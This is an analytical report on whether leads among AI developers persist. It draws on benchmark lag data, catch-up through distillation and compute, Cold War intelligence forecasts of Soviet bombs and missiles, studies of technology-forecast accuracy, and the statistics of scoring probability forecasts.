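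A forecaster who wants to measure a lead in calendar time should compare the dates on which two developers reached the same score, and average the gaps over several releases. Between the leading American companies, this gives a lead of weeks or a few months.

### How followers catch up

The best recent test of how fast a breakthrough spreads is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and o1-mini beat the old record by 6.6 points, more than any other new leader in the table. Epoch's data show when each rival first passed it:

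| Developer | First model to score higher than o1-mini | Months after o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 7.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 19 |

Four companies in two countries took between four and eight months to catch up. Meta took a year and a half despite having plenty of money and chips, so catching up is common but not guaranteed. Imitators in other industries typically took years.

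Rivals catch up quickly partly because they learn from a release what works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had shown it was possible. Rivals then get some of the details from publications. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Reproducing a method also takes less compute than finding it. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

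Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, for instance from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. They also move the other way, and the richer companies can pay more. An early-career researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders can also read what followers publish. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, this movement of people and ideas probably doesn't help followers much more than leaders.

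Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, favours the follower more clearly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Distillation can probably cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but the distilled model can be weaker than the original. On a hard mathematics test, R1 solved 80% of the problems, a distilled model of nearly the same size solved 73%, and one a twenty-fifth of the size solved 29%. Copied answers also can't fully replace the trial and error through which a model learns to reason.

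Parker Whitfill objects that followers can also use the leader's own model to do their research. Renting the model speeds up that research, while distillation improves the follower's own model.

Stealing a leader's weights would be the quickest way for a rival to catch up. The measured lags include the effects of any past theft, but these can't be separated from the effects of legitimate imitation. The lags also would not reflect a stolen model used only in private.

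Finally, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the same amount of work, at the same level of ability, about 11 months later. The estimate covers the cost of using models, not training them. It therefore bears mainly on how soon a poorer developer could run as many AI researchers as the leader runs today, though the leader would have better ones by then.

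### What holds followers back

The clearest barrier to catching up is compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. This affects experiments as well as final training, because experiments take up most of the compute that developers buy.

Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If those rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise by a third each year. At those rates, a company that started with half its rival's spending would catch up in about two and a half years.

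American export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to get AI chips, though they can rent chips abroad or smuggle them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the gap between American and Chinese AI will probably narrow little in the next two or three years, but the longer run is less certain because China may make more of its own chips.

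Leaders can also keep their strongest systems from followers. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and outsiders can't measure it. If the leader holds each model back for three months before release and the follower holds each back for one, a measured lag of seven months between releases means a true lag of 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 months.

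### Does compute predict the order?

Many forecasters expect the companies with the most compute to build the most capable models. For years, developers have improved their models by training larger ones on more chips, a practice known as scaling. If compute alone determined capability, forecasters could predict companies' future ranking from their current shares of chip purchases.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good software is a year behind. Chinese developers are about seven months behind, which corresponds to a 3.8-fold disadvantage in effective compute. If they have a tenth of the leader's hardware, they make up a factor of about 2.6 by other means. This rough estimate fits the view that distillation narrows the gap without closing it.

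Individual models fit the prediction much less well. Epoch's estimates of the computing operations used in training differ enormously between models with similar scores:

| Model | Released | Operations used in training | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
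| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times the compute of GPT-5 but scored three points lower. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a third of the compute. Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative and those for GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 likely.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how many operations the models took.

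Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because a developer needs compute to find better algorithms even if it then trains its models on fewer chips. Shares of compute would then help to predict who makes the next discovery first, but would be less useful for predicting how long the discovery stays exclusive. A rival can copy an algorithm in months but may need years to build data centres. If most progress comes from algorithms, leads depend more on secrecy than the scaling view implies.

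Fully automating AI research could strengthen the link between developers' compute and their rank, because the automated researchers would also run on chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls this a wildcard that could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

### Old measurements and a new kind of race

These data are of limited use for forecasting a self-improvement race because they cover released models, while a developer does its research with its best internal ones. If a leader began to hold models back for longer, the measured lag would shrink while the leader's real advantage grew.

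Benchmarks also become worse at showing large differences in ability as scores approach 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on a test of cyberattacks. Under CAISI's formula, a model with 12.5 times its rival's odds of success would score 93% on a hard test where the rival scores 50%, but 99.6% on an easy test where the rival scores 95%. A follower can therefore appear to catch up because the leader's score has almost no room to rise.

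The third limit is that the feedback loop barely existed for most of the period, since in early 2025 it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. The lags of 2023–25 and the speed with which rivals copied reasoning models therefore reflect a race between human researchers. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents heavily, and the value of that use has recently doubled about every month, according to *Data Insights*. Only the latest measurements could show an effect of that size.

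So far, measurements show no sign that followers are falling more months behind the leaders. Progress on the index sped up from 6 to 14 points a year, and followers sped up too. The gap in points still widened, because a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points at the old rate and equals about 8 at the new one. Among Chinese models, the lag at release fell from 7.6 months in January 2026 to 5.3 in July, whereas a compounding lead would make it grow.

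The next test of the lag is how soon a Chinese model matches Fable 5.2's score, which was about six points above Epoch's trend, at the upper edge of the range the trend allowed for. If one does so by about June 2027, the lag will have stayed at seven months. If none has by the end of that year, it will have roughly doubled.

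## How earlier forecasts of technology races fared

Forecasting when a Chinese model will match Fable 5.2 means forecasting when a follower will catch up with a leader. American intelligence analysts twice faced a similar question about the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. They predicted that the first Soviet atomic bomb would come nearly four years later than it did, and then predicted dozens of times as many Soviet missiles as there turned out to be. Researchers have since scored large sets of technology forecasts, but none of the main studies scored forecasts of who would lead.

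### The first Soviet bomb

In the late 1940s the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had to judge when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, and therefore how long the American monopoly would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's estimates. A collection of declassified documents edited by Burr (2009) also includes an estimate that several agencies made in July 1949.

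| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets had only one way of making bomb fuel | Mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

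The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. The first estimate, which the analysts called "at best educated guesswork", was the best, and the early end of its range was four months after the test. As the analysts learned more, they put more weight on 1953. In July 1948 they expected the bomb in about 60 months, but the test came 14 months later.

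The analysts had almost no direct information about the Soviet project, so they reasoned from its supply of uranium, the scarcest input. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade uranium ore, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2% uranium. The United States and Britain bought up foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. The analysts assumed that these controls were working.

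They also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States had built in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test, and at the same pace the Soviets would test a bomb in January 1950. But the Soviets could move faster than the Americans had, because they knew that a bomb was possible and had help from spies and German scientists. As late as 1950 the analysts did not believe that spying on the American project had helped.

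Some evidence contradicted the uranium argument. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts trusted reserve figures from prewar surveys and decided that a programme of that size was impossible with the known reserves. But the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

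After the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, which his July 1948 memorandum had called "remotely possible", according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The committee's chairman then read out the "most probable" date of mid-1953, which made the error 46 months. The analysts had attached no probability to either date, so nobody could say how wrong the estimate was.

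Forecasters who expect a chip shortage to hold China back are making the same kind of argument as the analysts who expected a uranium shortage to hold back the Soviet Union. The uranium shortage was real and did slow the Soviets, but the analysts were too certain of their estimate of Soviet supplies. Estimates of China's chips have a similar weakness, because some of the chips are smuggled.

### The missile gap

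In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later it launched the first satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. That February the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim.

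Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA, compare the joint estimate that the intelligence agencies issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
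| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961, only a year and a half ahead, the joint estimate was 35 to 50 times too high.

The analysts knew that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and inferred that they would deploy it widely. The SS-6 was a reliable rocket but a poor weapon, because it was huge and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The analysts were roughly right about what the Soviet Union could build, but its leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for a smaller successor.

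Signs of the mistake were visible at the time. By April 1960 an interagency working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a senior CIA analyst, calculated that the Soviet Union would need up to 500,000 construction workers to build a force of the expected size, but nobody had seen any trace of them. The Air Force replied that American spying was missing the evidence. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane, which ended the flights that might have settled the argument.

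The estimates also followed the interests of the agencies that made them. In August 1960 the Air Force, which operated American bombers and ICBMs, expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA's director expected 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. All of these figures were too high, but the Army and Navy, which had least to gain from a high estimate, came closest. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately.

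Better information soon corrected the forecast. The first usable satellite photographs arrived in August 1960, and in 1961 a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the Soviet ICBM force was almost nonexistent. The agencies' new estimate, published in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the current force at 10–25 launchers and predicted 75–125 for mid-1963. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

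CIA's *What was the Missile Gap* explains that officials arrived at the gap by comparing the American missiles already planned with a mistaken forecast of future Soviet ones. Any forecast of a lead compares two quantities, and the forecaster usually knows much less about one of them. An AI company estimating its lead, for example, can test its own unreleased models but not its rivals'.

### What systematic studies measured

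Two famous failures can't show how often forecasts fail, or in which direction they usually err. To find out, researchers have collected old forecasts and checked them.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested how nine features of a forecast related to its accuracy. Only the method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking mattered. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

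A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. By this rule, the CIA's July 1948 forecast of mid-1953 would have succeeded if the first Soviet atomic test had taken place between early 1952 and the end of 1954. About 38–39% of the forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking further.

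Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. One forecast was "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 ratings of how true the forecasts had proved, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely), and the average was 0.76.

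The difference between 14% and 0.76 comes largely from the scoring rules. If someone in 1995 forecast a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 1999, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely true, because the weapon existed by 2020. Under the rule Fye and colleagues used, it would be a failure, because the weapon came 21 years early and the rule allows only seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also dropped the forecasts' original caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". They did not count technologies that nobody had predicted.

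Forecasts about information technology did better than others in several studies. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for sensing, communication and computing, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Albright attributes this to the falling cost of computing, which was already a clear trend in 1967. AI capability also follows measurable trends, so it is probably one of the easier technologies to forecast.

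In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) had numerical probabilities, which the other studies lacked. In 1988 and 1997 they asked how likely it was that each of a list of countries "will officially declare itself in possession of nuclear weapons" within 5, 10 and 25 years, with a test explosion as evidence. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. There were only 13 respondents in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the respondents worked quickly.

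| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions over 25 years | 42 | 40 |
| Times the event happened | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
| Average squared error, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average squared error, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |

A forecaster who always answered 50% would have an error of 0.25. The specialists on nuclear weapons also beat a formula that gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, found that their advantage over the other forecasters grew with time. Given one country that acquired the bomb within 25 years and one that did not, the specialists gave the first a higher probability 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the other forecasters. Specialists on borders had no advantage. The forecasters as a group overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated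 changes to borders.

These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the researchers picked topics that change slowly. They required that less than 25% of cases change in 25 years, whereas first place in AI has changed hands every few months.

None of the three studies scored a forecast of who would lead. Fye and colleagues checked when events happened, and Kott and Perconti told their assessors to count a technology no matter which country had developed it. Tetlock and colleagues did ask about named countries, but only whether each would get nuclear weapons. They mention rankings of countries by economic output as another topic suited to long-range forecasts, but did not score any.

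Subtracting one date forecast from another does not give a good forecast of a lead either. If a forecaster expects the leader to reach some level in ten years and the follower in eleven, the predicted lead is one year, but each date could be three years off and still count as a success under the 30% rule. The subtraction works only if the two errors are nearly the same, for instance because the technology proves harder than expected for everyone.

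Studies of this kind have other weaknesses. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues and learned little from it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that most old forecasts are too vague to judge and don't include probabilities. There is also usually no simple baseline for comparison, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

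Short-range forecasts about AI are also hard to judge. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next year and grades them afterwards. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That 48% hit rate would be excellent for surprising predictions but poor for safe ones.

### "AI 2027" and its grades

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story of how AI might develop, written by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In the story, AI takes over all coding at a fictional American company early in 2027, and AI far beyond human ability follows by the end of the year.

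In the story, the leading company has a modest lead. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind, and in 2026 the best Chinese developer is about six months behind. Chinese spies steal one of the leader's models early in 2027, and by that autumn the Chinese are only about two months behind. But by then the leader's AI systems make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, so two months amount to almost nine years of progress at the old speed.

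The Chinese lag assumed in the story was close to the seven months in Epoch AI's scores for 2026, but the gaps between American companies have been smaller than in the story. These measurements cover released models, though, while the story is about the leader's internal ones. The authors did not give a probability that the lead would be this large or that it would last.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions about the pace of AI and estimated that it had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the speed in their AI 2027 scenario. Progress was surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering on which they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, with a median of 84%, though they think this is a worse measure.

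The story's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of that speed, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A slower takeoff also makes a given lead less valuable. When a follower starts six months after the leader, the leader is halfway through a 12-month takeoff but only a quarter of the way through a two-year one.

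### When will AI research be automated?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, has since revised its dates several times. One milestone it forecasts is the "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The next update, in the summer, changed the dates only slightly.

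The group made a much larger change in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

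In February 2026 the forecasters thought 2027 was too early, and in November they returned to it. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and these have moved their dates both earlier and later. But a date that can move by a year or more within a few months is a poor basis for predicting the order of companies that are a few months apart.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of idea production that most estimates of r start from, expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% is for a period one year shorter, so the disagreement is larger than the two figures suggest.

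Today's ranking matters more if automation arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2040. The company now in front has a fair chance of still being in front in 2027. By 2040, the lead would have changed about 40 times if it kept changing at the recent rate of about three times a year.

### Questions about who leads

Most current forecasts about advanced AI concern dates or speed. For example, in the survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people predicted how far AI would advance in a year. According to the AI Futures Project's website, the 2026 survey covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. METR's 2025 survey of experts and superforecasters was also about speed.

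On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month. Epoch AI's scores since March 2023 give a rough idea of how hard this is to predict. On about 80% of days, the company in first place was also first 30 days later. Always guessing OpenAI would have been right equally often, because OpenAI held first place about 80% of the time. A market price of 80% on the current leader would therefore add no information beyond this record. To improve on it, bettors would need to know something more, such as the date of a rival's next release.

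The monthly question can't show whether a lead lasts, because a company can lose first place and regain it between two bets. To estimate the chance of an unbroken lead, a forecaster has to combine the risks of each month. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people often fail to do this and answer for a long period as if it were a short one. First place changed hands 11 times in 44 months, an average of once every four months. If the chance of losing it is 25% every month, the chance of keeping it for a year is 0.75¹², or about 3%.

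This table sets out what the main forecasts ask:

| Forecast | Question | Answer | Can be settled | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Will AI outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028? | 35–65% | January 2028 | Date |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Will an intelligence explosion produce AI better than any human expert before 2029? | About 20% | January 2029 | Date |
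| METR's survey, 2025 | Will growth in effective compute triple by 2029? | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | 2029 | Speed |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | How far behind are the leader's rivals? | 3–9 months in the US, about 6 in China | Partly, from released models | Size of the lead |
| Monthly markets | Which company has the best model at the end of the month? | Changes daily | End of the month | Rank |
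| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Will open models fall away from the frontier? | Yes, with no probability | Judged wrong in 2026 | Whether a lead grows |

Aschenbrenner's forecast, in the last row, is the one closest to the question of whether a lead will last. His Situational Awareness essays predicted that open-source models would fade as the leading laboratories pulled ahead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main predictions against the evidence as of mid-2026. It rated three on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one, the prediction about open models, clearly wrong. The best open-weight models were then about four months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index.

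That is one prediction, graded by one person, and the essays' argument concerns a feedback loop that had barely started by 2026. Even so, the prediction failed, while the essays' forecasts of AI's general progress were mostly on track or still open, according to the scorecard. Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to keep new methods inside the leading companies, but so far they have leaked out within months.

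## What calibrated forecasts would require

Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fall behind but gave no probability, so a grader could only mark the prediction right or wrong. Probabilities allow a fairer test, because anyone can check their calibration over many forecasts. It is hard to find enough cases to do this for leads in AI.

### Scoring a probability

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts, and lower is better.

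Forecasters worsen their expected Brier score if they report anything other than their real estimates (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013). Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.25 for saying 10%, where lower is better.

A good score takes more than calibration. Suppose that 20 questions each ask whether a follower will catch a leader within a year, and that this happens six times. On ten of the questions the follower looked strong, and it caught up in five. On the other ten it looked weak, and it caught up in one. Three forecasters answered all 20:

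| Forecaster | Strong followers (5 of 10 caught up) | Weak followers (1 of 10 caught up) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the followers caught up, but she lacks discrimination, the ability to tell strong followers from weak ones. Ben has both calibration and discrimination. Cleo discriminates as well as Ben does, but her forecasts are too extreme, so she scores no better than if she had answered 50% every time.

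Statisticians can split the score into parts that measure each ability. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the usual version, in which the score equals the uncertainty of the questions, minus discrimination, plus miscalibration. Here the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for everyone. Discrimination lowers Ben's and Cleo's scores by 0.04 each, and miscalibration raises Cleo's by 0.08.

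Cleo's forecasts would be as useful as Ben's to a reader who knew that the events she gives a 90% chance happen half the time. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes a way to automate that correction by replacing stated probabilities with the frequencies at which the forecast events happened. People who believe that leads compound may be like Cleo, right about which developers are most likely to pull away but too confident that they will. Without a record of their past forecasts, nobody can tell how much to lower their probabilities.

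*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on one leaderboard in October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101. Both are far better than Ben's 0.17, but their questions may have been easier than his. A fair test therefore compares forecasters on the same questions, or compares them with someone like Ana who knows only the base rate.

### One race cannot test a forecaster

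Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that the first company to automate AI research will still lead ten years later, and another gives 60%. An observer who initially trusted both equally would become 86% confident in the second forecaster if the lead lasted (odds of 60 to 10), and 69% confident in the first if it did not (odds of 90 to 40).

Neither result would show that anyone was calibrated. Events with a 10% chance do happen, and the right probability may have been 30%.

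More races would quickly distinguish the two forecasts. After four independent races without a lasting lead, the evidence would favour the 10% forecast over the 60% forecast by about 26 to 1. But it would take far more races to establish that 10% was right, because four such results in a row would also happen 24% of the time if the true rate were 30%.

### How many cases it takes

If 25 independent cases have a true rate of 30%, the standard error of the observed frequency, its typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 25), or about 9 percentage points. Anything from 3 to 12 events would be unsurprising. If the true rate were only 20%, the count would still fall in that range about 90% of the time, so it would rarely show that a forecaster who kept saying 30% was wrong. Reducing the standard error to 5 points requires 84 independent cases.

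Even that many cases can mislead. Dimitriadis and colleagues looked at 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger. The usual way to check calibration is to sort forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and plot how often the event happened in each group. Sorting the Niamey forecasts into 9, 10 or 11 groups gave drastically different plots. They offer a method that chooses the groups automatically, but warn that its error bands assume independent or at least interchangeable cases.

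Lead changes in AI are not independent. The same three American companies are involved in nearly all of them, and a single release can change the ranking in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same day. If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions carry only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table applies this formula, with invented correlations, to a true rate of 30%:

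| Questions | Standard error if independent | With a correlation of 0.1 | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 points | 17 points | 26 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 15 points | 25 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 15 points | 25 points |

If the outcomes of forecasting questions have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, even a very large set of questions gives no more evidence about calibration than ten independent ones. Asking 400 questions about the same few companies in the same month would therefore provide little evidence. Questions about different skills, countries and years would help more, because their outcomes would be less correlated.

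### Which past cases count

Scarce data would matter less if forecasters agreed on a starting point. Suppose the estimate from history is a 10% chance of a lasting lead, and the estimate from models of the feedback loop is 60%. A forecaster who gives history 70% of the weight and the models 30% arrives at 25%, while one who reverses those weights arrives at 45%. Both accept the same evidence, but each 10% of the weight moved from one source to the other changes the forecast by 5 percentage points.

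Choosing the weight is a version of the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people who attended paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, who attended, is a Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99% based on everyone who attended, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. No one else there was both a scout and a Canadian, so there is no narrower group to estimate from.

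Like Alfred, the first company to automate AI research would belong to several reference classes. One is states that raced for weapons, where the base rate worked out for a ten-year lead was 20%. Another is firms that led young markets, 53% of which still led when researchers checked. A third is AI developers since 2023, none of which has stayed first for an unbroken year. The class that fits best, companies whose product does their research, has no earlier members.

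Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the frequency interpretation of probability and that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. A forecaster who calls 25% a personal judgment still has to decide which comparisons should inform it.

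Reference class forecasting means making that choice deliberately. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* contrasts it with the "inside view", which predicts from the details of the case. The method is most reliable when the past cases differ from the new one no more than they differ from one another, and past cases probably differ from self-improving AI by more than that. Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, complains that people now use "outside view" for many kinds of reasoning besides counting how often similar events happened. A forecaster who says that the outside view favours diffusion should be able to list the past cases that support this.

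Roth and Tolbert think the problem has no statistical solution for a single case but becomes manageable over many. Two models can be tested on just the questions where they disagree. Suppose there are 40 of these, the historical model gives each event a 20% chance, the feedback model gives each 50%, and 18 of the events happen. The observed rate of 45% is about four standard errors from the historical model's prediction and less than one from the feedback model's. The historical model is then wrong about this group of questions, and its owner can correct it. Two models can't both pass such tests and still disagree widely.

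### Questions that resolve soon

A question about a ten-year lead cannot supply 40 results, but shorter questions could. If the historical and feedback models give different probabilities for a shorter question, its result also changes the long forecast. Suppose the historical model gives a 20% chance that followers will fall more months behind over the next year, and the feedback model gives 60%. A forecaster starts with 70% of the weight on the historical model and a 25% chance of a lasting lead. If followers do fall further behind, the weight on the historical model drops to 44% and the chance of a lasting lead rises to 38%. If they don't, the weight rises to 82% and the chance falls to 19%.

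Each forecast also needs to be compared with simple baselines. A persistence baseline assumes that things will stay as they are, and a trend baseline assumes that they will keep changing at the same rate. These baselines are hard to beat. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters did not beat either baseline. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the persistence baseline and none that it beat the trend baseline.

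Someone who always gave the company in first place its historical 80% chance of being first 30 days later would have a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who knew something about release schedules, said 95% in half of the months and 65% in the other half, and was right at those rates would score about 0.14. Showing at two standard errors that this improvement was more than luck would take about 100 independent questions. At one question a month, that is more than eight years, so a programme has to ask many kinds of question at once.

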